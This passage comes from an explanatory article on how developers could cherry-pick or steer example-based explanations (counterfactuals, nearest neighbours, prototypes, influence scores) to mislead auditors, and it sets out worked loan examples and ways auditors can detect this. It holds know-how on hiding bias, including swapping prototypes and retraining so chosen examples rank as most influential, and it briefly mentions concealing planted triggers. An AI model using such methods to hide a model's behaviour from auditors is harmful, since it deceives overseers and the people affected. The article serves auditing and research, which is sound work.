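The two choices without an equivalent in the table favour the developer. A developer can retrain a model until it produces better examples, but an appraiser can't change the housing market to get better comparables. So the appraisal studies are good evidence of what people do when they have a target and some discretion, but they don't show how much discretion a particular algorithm leaves.

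### Are explanations worth anything between opposed parties?

Bordt and colleagues argue against after-the-fact explanations between opposed parties, partly because the developer has a motive to pick a convenient one. The law calls for explanations so that people can trust decisions or contest them, and a false explanation helps with neither. But a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a refusal, because there are many reasonable ways to summarise its many features and the complicated boundary between approval and refusal. An examiner therefore can't show that the developer's choice of summary is wrong, as there is no correct explanation to compare it with.

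An explanation may reveal little about a classifier. In one of their experiments, they trained a classifier on breast cancer records, and it was right 96% of the time. They then trained the same kind of classifier on random labels, so it learned nothing useful. The feature lists explaining the two classifiers were hard to tell apart.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can't query the model can't check whether the developer's explanations have anything to do with it. An examiner with query access doesn't need the explanations, because she can test directly whether the model treats men and women differently. They advise her to do that and ignore the explanations.

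Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) support the first half of this dilemma in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*. They consider users who pool their decisions and explanations to look for contradictions, and conclude that for complex data with many features, this may not be enough to tell whether the explanations are made up.

The obvious reply is to fix the rule so that the developer has no choice. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives this reply some mathematical support. Bordt and von Luxburg worked on both this paper and the 2022 one. The paper starts with everything the recipient knows before the explanation, which is the kind of model and its decision in this case. Many possible models fit that description. An explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions about other people that was previously possible.

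If the model can be arbitrarily complex, a counterfactual that merely works is uninformative by this test. The refused woman learns that one particular changed application would have succeeded, but the model could still do anything with everyone else's. No number of extra counterfactuals would help. But the same counterfactual becomes informative if she knows it was chosen because it is the closest one, since she then also knows that the model refuses every application closer to hers, which rules out a lot.

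Günther and colleagues note that counterfactual software uses approximate searches, so it may not find the closest counterfactual. They also think an explanation must at least be informative, but that this alone doesn't make it useful.

The theorem doesn't cover nearest neighbours, but a similar point applies. If a bank shows five refused applicants without a rule for choosing them, we learn only that five such people exist. If they are the five closest to the applicant in question from a known pool, we also learn that the pool contains no approved applicant closer than the fifth. This is useful to an auditor, although a complicated model could still approve someone outside the pool who falls between two of the neighbours.

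A fixed rule helps only if the developer has to follow it. In response to Bordt and colleagues, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) designed *ExpProof*, a system to enforce such a rule. The developer first publishes a commitment, a cryptographic record that fixes the model without revealing it. Each explanation then comes with a proof that the developer computed it from that model by the agreed method. The developer and the customer both contribute to the random seed, so neither can choose it alone. In tests, a customer's computer checked each proof in at most 0.12 seconds.

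Yadav and colleagues tested the system on LIME's feature lists, not on example-based explanations. The system also can't stop a developer from trying many models and rules in private, then committing to the most flattering combination.

Fixing the rule answers part of the objection. The developer can no longer choose a new explanation for each applicant, and the reader can tell what a list of examples rules out. But the rule may still be a bad one, and an auditor who wants to know whether a bank discriminates would still do better to test the model directly. Fixing the rule matters most for people like the refused woman, who usually can't query the model themselves.

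### Honest disagreement

Two honest developers can explain the same decision with different examples because their methods measure different things. Researchers call this the disagreement problem. Goethals and colleagues cite research suggesting that most developers choose between conflicting explanations by arbitrary rules of thumb, such as personal preference. They call the choice manipulation only when a developer knowingly picks an explanation for the developer's own benefit. Hinns and colleagues use a broader definition that doesn't consider intent.

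Intent is hard to prove, but an auditor can ask when the developer fixed the rule for choosing examples and whether it kept records of the alternatives. If the developer chose a distance measure last year and has used it for every applicant since, a different result under another measure is ordinary disagreement. If the measure changes from case to case and the changes always keep gender out of the explanation, the developer is probably cherry-picking.

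There can also be a good reason to leave gender out. Someone who wants to know how to get a loan next time needs advice she can act on, and she can't act on being told that a man would have been accepted. Huang and Grote point out that the features a person can change are mostly not the ones that would show discrimination, so we can't expect one counterfactual to both give useful advice and reveal discrimination. Bob could have given Alice the same advice about her income and experience without cherry-picking if he had told her that he considered only changes she could make. But she still wouldn't have learned that the model would have accepted her as a man. For this reason, Huang and Grote propose letting applicants test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own.

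## Can nearest-neighbour explanations be steered?

Nearest-neighbour explanations are easy to steer if a separate program retrieves the neighbours after the model has produced its output. Steering is harder if the output is a vote among those neighbours, because changing the neighbours can also change the decision.

A nearest-neighbour search turns the new case into a list of numbers, measures the distance from that list to every case in the example pool, sorts the pool by distance, and shows the closest few. In the simplest version, the numbers are copied directly from the application form.

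### Six past applicants

Suppose a loan applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 20, both in thousands of euros. The example pool holds six past applicants. Applicant A differs from the new one by 2 in income and 10 in debt, so the straight-line distance is √(2² + 10²), or about 10.20. The table gives this distance for all six, along with the distances if the developer doubles every income difference or every debt difference.

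| Past applicant | Income | Debt | Outcome | Equal weights | Income doubled | Debt doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 30 | Refused | 10.20 | 10.77 | 20.10 |
| B | 38 | 29 | Refused | 9.22 | 9.85 | 18.11 |
| C | 50 | 21 | Approved | 10.05 | 20.02 | 10.20 |
| D | 31 | 20 | Approved | 9.00 | 18.00 | 9.00 |
| E | 41 | 32 | Refused | 12.04 | 12.17 | 24.02 |
| F | 49 | 19 | Approved | 9.06 | 18.03 | 9.22 |
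| **Three nearest** | | | | D, F, B | B, A, E | D, F, C |

With equal weights, the list contains two approvals and one refusal. Doubling the weight on income gives three refusals, and doubling the weight on debt gives three approvals. All three lists contain only true records.

Increases smaller than doubling also work. Giving debt 10% more weight is enough to produce three approvals. Giving income 14% more weight puts two refusals on the list, and 35% more puts three there.

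Even a standard rule can give either answer. If the developer divides each difference by that feature's range in the pool, the nearest three are D, F and C. But if the pool also included someone with an income of 45 and a debt of 60, the same rule would return B, A and E. As with the counterfactuals, a case that is not on the list can change the ranking of the others.

Steering is often harder than in this example, where the refused applicants match the new one on income, the approved ones match on debt, and the three nearest are almost equally close. If the bank had refused everyone remotely similar, no modest change to the weights would bring an approved applicant into the explanation.

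### When the neighbours make the decision

With three neighbours and equal weights, a nearest-neighbour classifier would approve our applicant by two votes to one. Doubling the weight on income would make the vote a unanimous refusal. A developer who wants to show three refused neighbours therefore has to refuse the applicant too, and the new weights apply to everyone else. As *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) puts it, the neighbours show which training cases are "driving the prediction".

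Ties give the developer a little room to choose which cases the reader sees. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, note that several cases can be equally distant, so the closest few may not be uniquely defined. If the bank adds the income and debt differences together, D is at a distance of 9 and F at 10, while B and C tie at 11. The vote approves the applicant either way, but the reader sees one refusal or none, depending on the tie-breaker.

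Suppose a neural network refused the applicant and a separate program looks up the neighbours. The bank can then use any of the three weightings without changing the refusal. Showing B, A and E would make the refusal look routine, while showing D, F and C would make it look odd. Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation*, say that all existing methods require someone to choose both the network layer and the distance by hand. Their method avoids those choices, but it retrains part of the model slightly for each case, and the neighbours drift if the retraining goes on too long. An auditor would have to check the retraining settings instead.

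### Choosing a layer

An input's nearest neighbours can change completely from one layer of a neural network to another. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, ran 2,048 web texts through 24 language models and looked up the ten nearest neighbours of each text. One text about ice climbing had entirely different neighbours at layers 10 and 30 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Many of the neighbours at layer 10 ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so that layer may have been matching a superficial feature.

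Wolfram and Schein found that layers at similar relative depths tended to give similar neighbours across all the models they compared. For the same text, layer 10 of Llama shared seven of its ten neighbours with layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B, a separately trained model with more layers. A developer who picks an unusual layer is therefore still showing a real pattern in the model, which makes the choice easier to defend.

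Adjacent layers differ less. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) measured how many neighbours carry over from each layer to the next in 31 models. In models built to generate text, and in embedding models based on them, more neighbours carried over in the last third of the layers, nearest the output, than in the first third. In encoder models, the other main family, the rate hardly changed with depth.

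The layer also affects whether the neighbours agree. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) looked up the 75 nearest training cases at every layer of an image classifier and found that they belonged to fewer classes the closer the layer was to the output. A developer who wants unanimous neighbours therefore has a reason to use a late layer, but so does an honest developer, because late layers are closer to the decision.

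An applicant can't see which layer the bank used. The retrieval code records it, and an auditor with the code and the model can recompute the neighbours at other layers.

### Choosing a distance

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) compared 14 ways of ranking training examples on six datasets of images, text and tables. They checked how often the top-ranked example belonged to the class that the model had predicted. On average, it did so 61.5% of the time when examples were ranked by straight-line distance between the raw inputs, and 88.0% of the time when they were ranked by the same distance in the last hidden layer. With the dot product, another common measure, the figure in that layer was only 57.9%, partly because the dot product favours examples whose embeddings contain large numbers.

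The best measure scored 99.6%. It compares how two cases would each change the model's parameters during training. The calculation uses the cases' class labels, which helps explain the near-perfect score. Hanawa and colleagues recommend this measure because people may stop trusting a model if a picture of a dog is used to explain why it labelled an image a cat. But for an auditor, the most useful case may be a similar applicant with the opposite outcome. A measure that almost never puts such a case first could hide unequal treatment.

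Hanawa and colleagues also replaced the trained model with an untrained one. Distances between raw inputs gave exactly the same ranking because they don't depend on the model. The rankings from some measures that use hidden layers also changed surprisingly little on two datasets. An auditor can't learn much about how a model decides from neighbours that stay the same when the model is replaced.

Some published methods deliberately skip the nearest cases. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) describes one that looks for examples more typical of the predicted class. In a test on 100 images, its examples were at an average distance of 6.87, compared with 4.92 for the true nearest neighbours. Ranking by influence score changes the list even more. In *RelatIF* (2020), the most influential examples and the nearest neighbours overlapped by at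 most 2.7%. A bank that promises only "similar cases" could use either method without breaking that promise.

Developers can also have a legitimate reason to see examples before they settle on a distance measure. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* recommends looking at the neighbours of wrongly predicted cases for clues to a better one. Doing this with old test cases is normal engineering. It becomes cherry-picking when developers adjust the distance after seeing the neighbours of a disputed refusal, so an auditor should ask which cases they looked at.

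If the bank reports the distances, an auditor may be able to infer the weights from them. A reported distance of 9.85 for B fits a calculation that doubles income differences, whereas equal weights would give 9.22. An auditor who sees only the three names and their records can infer much less.

### Retraining the model

Developers can also change an item's nearest neighbours by retraining the same model. *Link Prediction or Perdition* (Méroué, Gandon and Monnin, 2026) studied this in models that fill in missing facts in databases, such as which disease a drug treats. Each model was trained five times, changing only the random seeds. In one case, accuracy was almost identical from run to run, but two runs shared on average only 5.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours.

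Using a different graphics processor with the same seeds caused about as much change as new seeds did. So if an auditor retrains the bank's model and gets different neighbours, that doesn't show the bank cheated. To check the list, the auditor needs the saved model that produced it. If the bank didn't keep that model, nobody can tell an honest list from one picked out of several training runs.

Switching embedding models can have a similar effect. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, ran 100 queries on a collection of 5,000 documents with three text-embedding models. The top 50 results from any two models overlapped by only 43% to 54%. By contrast, repeating a search with the same model and settings can give identical results, so a developer can't simply blame chance if an auditor's rerun gives different ones.

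### Changing the pool

Adding or removing past cases changes the list in a more predictable way. Wang and colleagues started with about 7,920 documents and added 25% more. On average, new documents replaced about 20% of the original top 50. The remaining documents stayed in the same order.

This is what we'd expect, because the distance between two cases doesn't normally depend on what else is in the pool. So if two lists for the same applicant rank the same past cases in a different order, an auditor can infer that the bank changed the model, the distance or the applicant's data, and not only the pool. The exception is a distance scaled by the range of the pool, as in the example above, where one extra person reversed the result.

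Deletions are harder to spot from the explanation alone. If the bank removed D and F from our pool, equal weights would return B, C and A, and the list wouldn't show that anyone was missing. The evidence would be in the bank's other records, such as a gap in the application numbers or a loan that appears in its accounts but not in the pool.

### Small changes to the applicant

Changing the applicant's own record can also change the neighbours. If our applicant's debt were 23 instead of 20, the three nearest at equal weights would be B, A and E, all refused. A bank could get this result by using an out-of-date debt figure. An auditor could catch this by comparing the bank's input with the original application.

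Ghosh and colleagues explain why such changes matter in embeddings too. When two stored cases are almost equally close to the input, a tiny change to the input can swap their order, and ordinary embeddings don't guarantee any gap between them. The researchers took 200 training images, changed the brightness or added random noise, and checked whether each image's nearest neighbour was still its own original. Standard distances matched unchanged images well but did worse as the changes grew. The new method held up better, but it also failed against adversarial changes, which are small changes designed to fool the model. The paper reports that failure in one sentence, without figures.

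*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* suggests that such tampering can leave detectable signs. Under every attack it tested, fewer neighbours matched the model's final prediction than for ordinary images. But the mismatch was smaller for some attacks, and an attack that makes most neighbours come from the wrong class is harder to detect.

### Can anyone check the word "nearest"?

Dasgupta and colleagues propose two measures of how faithfully an explanation reflects a model. One is consistency, the chance that another person who gets the same explanation also gets the same decision. Suppose the bank shows each applicant one neighbour, and 100 applicants see D. If the model approves 70 of them, consistency is 0.7 for those 70 and 0.3 for the other 30. A nearest-neighbour classifier that shows the cases it used always scores 1, because the same cases produce the same vote.

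Sufficiency is the chance that another person the explanation applies to gets the same decision, even if the bank would have given them a different explanation. This requires a rule for when D "applies" to someone. D could apply to people whose nearest stored case is D, but checking this requires the pool. An applicant who sees only B can't know that D and F are closer. Alternatively, D could apply to everyone within a fixed distance of it. An auditor who can query the model can then test sufficiency by submitting invented applicants within that distance.

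A steered explanation can have perfect consistency. Suppose the bank searches only past refusals when it explains a refusal, and only past approvals when it explains an approval. Everyone shown B has then been refused, so consistency is 1. Our refused applicant would get B, A and E at equal weights, although D and F are closer. Measuring sufficiency can expose the problem, because the model may approve other people who are close to B.

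Both measures are also hard to estimate when there are many possible explanations, because an auditor has to see the same explanation more than once to compare decisions. Dasgupta and colleagues tried this with a decision tree that had 2,048 possible explanations and a true score of 1, and needed about 4,300 records before the estimate reached 0.9. They also prove that if explanations never repeat, even a very large sample may not distinguish a perfect method from one that scores 0.5. An auditor who has the pool and the model can avoid this problem by re-ranking every case.

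### Has anyone steered neighbours on purpose?

None of these studies tried to mislead an auditor. They measured how much neighbours change when researchers vary the layer, the distance, the training run or the pool. Their results show that a developer may have very different lists of neighbours to choose from, but not how often one of those lists would hide discrimination. The measurements come mostly from language models, text search, images and databases of facts, so a credit model with 20 features may behave differently.

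A direct test would take a lending model with a known bias and, without changing the model, let a developer try different layers, distance measures and example pools to find neighbours that conceal the bias. It would then count how often the developer succeeds. Without such a test, the evidence that developers could steer real explanations this way is indirect, and there is no estimate of how often they do.

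## Can prototypes be chosen or replaced to mislead?

Developers can mislead with prototypes, but how they do it depends on the kind of prototype. A prototype may be a representative case picked from a dataset, such as a typical refused applicant. Poché and colleagues note that most methods pick these cases without using the model, so the cases describe the data rather than how the model decides. Some models instead store prototypes internally and decide by comparing each new input with them.

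An auditor who has the data can measure how unrepresentative a developer's hand-picked cases are. Replacing stored prototypes is riskier for the developer because it can change the model's decisions. Even so, researchers have replaced the prototypes in bird classifiers with pieces of car photographs, and the best classifier lost only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

### Scoring a hand-picked set

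Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, choose prototypes with a criterion called maximum mean discrepancy. It measures how badly a small set represents a full dataset, using a kernel, which is a function that scores how similar two cases are. For n cases x and m prototypes z, the squared discrepancy is

(1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

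The score is the average similarity within the dataset, minus twice the average similarity between the dataset and the prototypes, plus the average similarity among the prototypes. Lower scores are better, so a set of prototypes does well if its members resemble many cases without duplicating each other.

Suppose a bank has refused six applicants. Three earn €20,000, €21,000 and €22,000, and the other three earn €40,000, €41,000 and €42,000. The bank presents the applicants on €20,000 and €22,000 as typical to suggest that it refuses only people on low incomes.

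Let the similarity of two applicants be 2^(−d²), where d is the gap between their incomes in thousands of euros. Equal incomes score 1, a gap of €1,000 scores 0.5, a gap of €2,000 scores 0.0625, and applicants from different income groups score almost 0. The average similarity within the dataset is 0.285.

| Prototypes shown | Average similarity to the dataset | Average similarity to each other | Squared discrepancy |
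|---|---|---|---|
| €21,000 and €41,000 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.118 |
| €20,000 and €22,000 | 0.260 | 0.531 | 0.295 |
| €21,000 and €22,000 | 0.297 | 0.750 | 0.441 |

The criterion selects the applicants on €21,000 and €41,000, one from the middle of each group. Nine of the 15 possible pairs score better than the bank's pair.

Kim and colleagues find criticisms, the cases the prototypes represent badly, by subtracting each case's average similarity to the prototypes from its average similarity to the dataset. With the bank's pair, the largest difference is 0.333, for the applicant on €41,000, the most typical member of the group the bank left out. With the criterion's pair, the difference is only about 0.01 for each of the four remaining applicants.

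All these scores depend on the kernel. If the bank treated any two different incomes as completely dissimilar, all 15 pairs would score 0.333, so the bank's pair would look no worse than the others. Kim and colleagues left the effect of the choice of kernel to future work. An auditor should therefore choose the kernel, or at least try several.

For large datasets, Kim and colleagues build the set of prototypes by adding the best remaining case at each step. They prove that, under certain conditions, this achieves at least 63% of the best possible value of their objective, which rises as the discrepancy falls. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides that share the paper's title, asks what happens to those conditions when the dataset is very large. One condition caps the similarity between any two different cases at 1/273 for a dataset of six cases, and at about one trillionth for 10,000. When the kernel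 is narrow enough to meet that cap, almost all sets of the same size get the same score.

An auditor doesn't need the guarantee to prove that the developer didn't show the best set of prototypes, because finding one set with a lower discrepancy is enough. Comparing the developer's set with a few thousand random ones would help to show whether the gap is large enough to matter.

### How a network uses stored prototypes

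In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained ProtoPNet to recognise 200 bird species. The model stores ten prototypes for each species. It converts a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of embeddings, each roughly representing one patch of the image. For every prototype, it finds the patch with the closest embedding and converts its distance d from the prototype into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)). The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero.

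The network then adds up the weighted scores for each species and predicts the species with the highest total. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 against a stored woodpecker head, and the wing scored 4.392 against a stored wing.

During the first stage of training, a prototype is a list of numbers that doesn't correspond to any picture. A step called projection then replaces it with the embedding of the nearest patch from the training photographs of the same species. After that, the developer can show that patch and correctly say that the network compares new birds with it.

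Chen and colleagues prove that if projection moves the prototypes only slightly, it can't change a correct prediction that has a big enough lead over the runner-up. Under the theorem's assumptions, with ten prototypes per species, the lead needed is about 14 to 16 points, more than twice the score for the woodpecker's head. The theorem doesn't cover replacing a prototype with something far away.

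A prototype of this kind also shows only part of a case. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, reserves the term "case-based" for prototypes that correspond to whole patients. A doctor who sees only one patch of an earlier patient's scan can't tell whether the two patients are otherwise alike.

### Which prototypes the reader sees

A reader usually sees only the few prototypes with the highest scores, which may not be enough to explain the decision. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives a made-up example with two species of penguin. In one image, the prototype of a royal penguin's beak scores 8 and no other prototype scores above 3, so royal wins with a weighted total of 115 to emperor's 47. In another image, the same beak prototype scores 8, but two emperor prototypes score 6 and 7, so emperor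 wins by 137 to 115. An explanation with only the top prototype would show the royal beak for both images, although the network labels the second one an emperor.

Ranking the prototypes by score multiplied by weight would fix this example, since the top prototype for the second image would then be an emperor's neck patch. But a developer who can switch between the two rankings could exploit that choice too.

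Soria and colleagues calculated how many of the top prototypes a reader would need to see before the decision was guaranteed. The average was 8.8 for handwritten digits, 24.9 for cars and 239.3 for birds. They conclude that nearly all the usual explanations from the networks they tested are misleading. Their standard is strict, because it counts any combination of scores that would change the decision, even one that no real photograph would produce. But an explanation that shows ten prototypes when hundreds matter is still selective, and the developer decides how many to show.

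The developer can also change which prototypes the network uses. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, built a tool that keeps the stored prototypes but searches for other sets of weights that work about as well. They added coloured squares to some training photographs, then asked 31 people recruited online to remove the prototypes that were based on the squares. The participants removed 80.8 prototypes on average, and accuracy fell by only 0.5 percentage points.

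A developer could also use this repair tool to remove embarrassing prototypes. An auditor would see a cleaner set and nearly the same accuracy. The removed prototypes would have no weight in the decision, but others can take over their role. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight on another that looked fairly different. The auditor would have to test whether the remaining prototypes respond to the same unwanted feature.

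Some prototypes cannot be removed without a large loss of accuracy. In a skin-cancer classifier with 21 prototypes, Donnelly and colleagues removed nine suspicious ones, and accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. The tool warned against removing a tenth. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

### Bird classifiers with car prototypes

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested whether the prototypes need to show the right kind of object. They used ProtoViT, a newer network that also has a projection step, and trained three versions with different designs to recognise the same 200 bird species. They then replaced the stored prototypes with the closest matches from photographs of cars and readjusted the network. In a second test, they took the replacements from 2,044 photographs of 13 other bird species. The task was still to name the bird species in the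 test photographs.

| Version of ProtoViT | Original bird prototypes | Other bird species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

With car prototypes, the best version lost 1.5 percentage points of accuracy and the smallest lost 6.7. In the best version, car prototypes worked as well as prototypes of other birds. Its accuracy with car prototypes was 85.7%, almost identical to the 85.8% originally published for ProtoViT, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the replacement.

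In the explanation for one photograph of a least auklet, a small seabird, the strongest evidence was the similarity between the bird's eye and a car headlight, which scored 3.23 out of a possible 4. Another prototype matched black wings with black car doors. Anyone who saw the whole car would notice the swap, but Baniecki and Biecek point out that it may be hard to spot when the reader sees only small patches. Prototypes from other bird species would be even harder to notice, because they look like what the reader expects.

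A high similarity score means only that two embeddings are close. A network can locate a new image in the embedding space by its distance from each prototype. This requires the prototypes to be spread out, but they don't need to resemble the image. Accuracy therefore can't confirm that the prototypes show which features the network uses. The matches weren't random, though. Many paired blue with blue or red with red, which suggests that the network relied heavily on colour.

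The experiment doesn't show that a developer can attach any picture to any decision. Baniecki and Biecek used the closest car patches they could find, and choosing patches purely for appearance might reduce accuracy much more. Using car photographs in the normal projection step, without their matching method, lowered accuracy by about 12.5 points on average. The researchers also didn't try to use prototypes of textbook tumours to hide a bias, such as a medical network's reliance on a ruler in the photograph.

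### Similar to whom?

The objection behind the car experiment goes back to Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*. They argued that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense to people only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They showed that the network can give high similarity scores to patches that look different to people, and low scores to patches that look alike.

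In one experiment, researchers added noise too faint for people to see to photographs of birds. The network still named the species correctly, but a prototype of a bird's head now matched the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the real head had received. The network can therefore rate two patches as similar even when they look nothing alike to people.

In the other experiment, the researchers compressed the training photographs of half the species in a way people could barely see. When they gave the network uncompressed test photographs of those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply. The network had learned to rely on traces of compression, but its explanations still pointed to parts of birds. A similar problem could arise by accident, for instance if a hospital combined scans from two machines. An auditor who saw sensible-looking prototypes would have no reason to suspect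 it.

Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution but don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They report that training on deliberately altered images makes the matches more stable but lowers accuracy somewhat.

### Does the developer's control matter?

Baniecki and Biecek assume an attacker with full access to the model and its data. This requirement makes outsiders less of a concern, but a developer who wants to mislead an auditor already has that access.

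Projection makes an honest prototype identical to the embedding of some training patch, so an auditor can run the training photographs through the network and look for a patch at distance zero from the prototype. Car prototypes would fail this test unless the developer had also added photographs of cars to the training file.

However, passing the test shows only that the prototype comes from a real training image. To confirm that it was the nearest patch, the auditor also needs the prototype as it was before projection. If the developer didn't save that version, the auditor can't tell whether the developer chose a more flattering patch from the same class instead.

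### Other designs and newer defences

Some networks, such as PIP-Net, have no projection step. PIP-Net learns its prototypes partly by comparing altered copies of the same image. Baniecki and Biecek acknowledge that their replacement method doesn't work on it, but they found that its explanations can conceal a trigger that someone has planted in the model. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) found that PIP-Net's prototypes were the most stable of those tested when the images changed slightly. But because no training patch defines a PIP-Net prototype, the developer has to choose images to illustrate it, and those images can be cherry-picked.

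Baniecki and Biecek suggest concept bottleneck models for secure applications. These models first predict named features, such as a black wing, that people have labelled in the training data, and then use those features to make the decision. The explanation therefore consists of named features rather than examples, and an auditor can compare each one with the picture. But the labels are expensive, and they warn that newer versions that generate labels automatically may be open to manipulation. When they wrote, nobody had tested whether a planted trigger could be hidden in such a model.

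Researchers have also developed better tests of whether prototypes mean anything to people. *ProtoQuant* (2026) takes the ten image patches closest to a prototype and measures what share of them show the same labelled part, such as a wing. A low share would expose a prototype that matches wings, feet and background alike. But the test could miss a prototype that is pictured as a car headlight and consistently matches birds' eyes, because all ten patches would show an eye. An auditor should also check that the prototype's own picture shows the same part as the patches.

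Several newer defences try to make the similarity scores more stable. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) tested a prototype network for bird calls by altering its inputs to imitate randomly chosen prototypes. With ordinary training, a combined stability score fell below 0.49 under moderate changes. The best form of adversarial training, which includes altered inputs in the training data, kept it at 0.57 even under the largest changes. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) instead limits how much a small change in the input can affect the output. These methods protect against input tampering, but they don't stop a developer from choosing the prototypes.

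Soria and colleagues propose showing enough evidence to guarantee the decision, and *Beyond L₂* (2026) extends the method to other kinds of prototype network. A developer using this method couldn't leave out a prototype required for the guarantee. The drawback is that the explanations can be long, and few readers will study 239 prototypes for one bird.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) addresses a different weakness, that a patch's embedding can also carry information from the rest of the image. In its method, the score for each part of an object depends only on the patches that the explanation credits, and the part scores add up exactly to the class total. If the explanation credits a wing, pixels elsewhere can't have produced that part of the score. The method also shows each part next to the same part in training images of the predicted class, so an auditor would still need to know how the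 developer selected those images.

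## Can influence scores be made to point at chosen training data?

A developer can train a model so that a chosen training example ranks as the most influential, at least if the model is small. In the main study of this, researchers succeeded with 64% to 88% of the examples they tried, and the model lost at most three percentage points of accuracy. They did not change the training data, and they calculated the scores correctly, so an auditor who repeated the calculation on the altered model would get the same scores.

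Influence scores can also be badly wrong without any tampering. This gives a dishonest developer an excuse, because an odd list of examples may result from a poor estimate rather than manipulation.

### How the score works

Suppose the bank wants to use influence scores to identify the past applications that most affected its refusal of the 30-year-old woman. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) avoids retraining the model for each application by adapting a shortcut from robust statistics, the study of how far unusual data can distort a result.

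The shortcut starts from the model's loss, a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the correct answer for a case. Training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss on the training data. A refused applicant has no known correct answer, so researchers can use the model's own decision instead. The influence of a training example z on a test case t is then

I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

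The rightmost term in the formula, ∇L(z), is the training gradient. It lists how fast the loss on z changes as each parameter increases, which shows which parameters would have to change for the model to fit z better. If the model already fits z almost perfectly, every number in the list is close to zero.

H is the Hessian, a table that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained model. Multiplying the training gradient by the inverse of H gives an estimate of how far the parameters would move if z counted for more. The same gradient moves them only a little in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving further would quickly raise the average loss on the training data, and much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

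The test gradient, ∇L(t), converts that movement into a change in the loss on the woman's case. It is the only factor that depends on her application.

Because of the minus sign, a positive score means that giving z more weight would raise the loss on her case and make the model less sure of the refusal. A negative score means z supports the refusal. Some researchers reverse the signs, as in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), where a positive score means the model would be less confident without the example. An auditor has to know which convention the bank uses to avoid mistaking examples that support the refusal for ones that weaken it.

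The developer must also decide what "most influential" means. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, note that ranking examples by the absolute size of their scores is as valid as ranking them by how much they help or harm. A bank can therefore draw several different lists from one set of scores, and it should state in its selection rule which one it shows.

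### Two models with the same decisions

All three factors depend on the model's parameters, so changing the parameters can change the ranking. The decisions don't have to change with it.

A simpler bank might look at only one number x for each applicant, such as savings minus debts in tens of thousands of euros. Its model has a single parameter θ and estimates the probability of repayment as σ(θx), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns any number into a probability. The bank approves anyone whose probability is above one half, so for any positive θ it approves everyone with a positive x and refuses everyone with a negative x.

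The training file contains two past applicants who repaid their loans, one at x = 1 and one at x = 3. The training gradient for each is −x σ(−θx). The test gradient and the Hessian are the same for both, so the applicant with the larger x σ(−θx) has more influence. The factor x is larger for the applicant at 3, but σ(−θx), the probability the model gives to the wrong outcome, is always smaller.

| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 2 |
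|---|---|---|
| Relative influence of the applicant at x = 1 | 0.378 | 0.119 |
| Relative influence of the applicant at x = 3 | 0.547 | 0.007 |
| Estimated probability of repayment at x = 1 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Estimated probability of repayment at x = 3 | 0.82 | 0.998 |

At θ = 0.5, the applicant at x = 3 has more influence than the applicant at x = 1. At θ = 2, the model predicts the x = 3 applicant's outcome with near certainty, so that applicant's gradient is close to zero, and the applicant at x = 1 has 16 times as much influence. Both models approve and refuse the same people, so they are equally accurate on any test.

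### What could give the change away?

An auditor can't tell the two models apart from their approvals and refusals alone, but can if the probabilities are also visible, because the estimate at x = 1 is 0.62 in the first model and 0.88 in the second. Repayment records would help show which estimate is realistic. If about 62% of applicants with x = 1 repay, the second model is far too confident.

A smaller change can also reverse the order. The two applicants have equal influence when θ is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69, so moving θ from 0.65 to 0.75 is enough. This raises the probability at x = 1 only from 0.657 to 0.679, which few auditors would notice.

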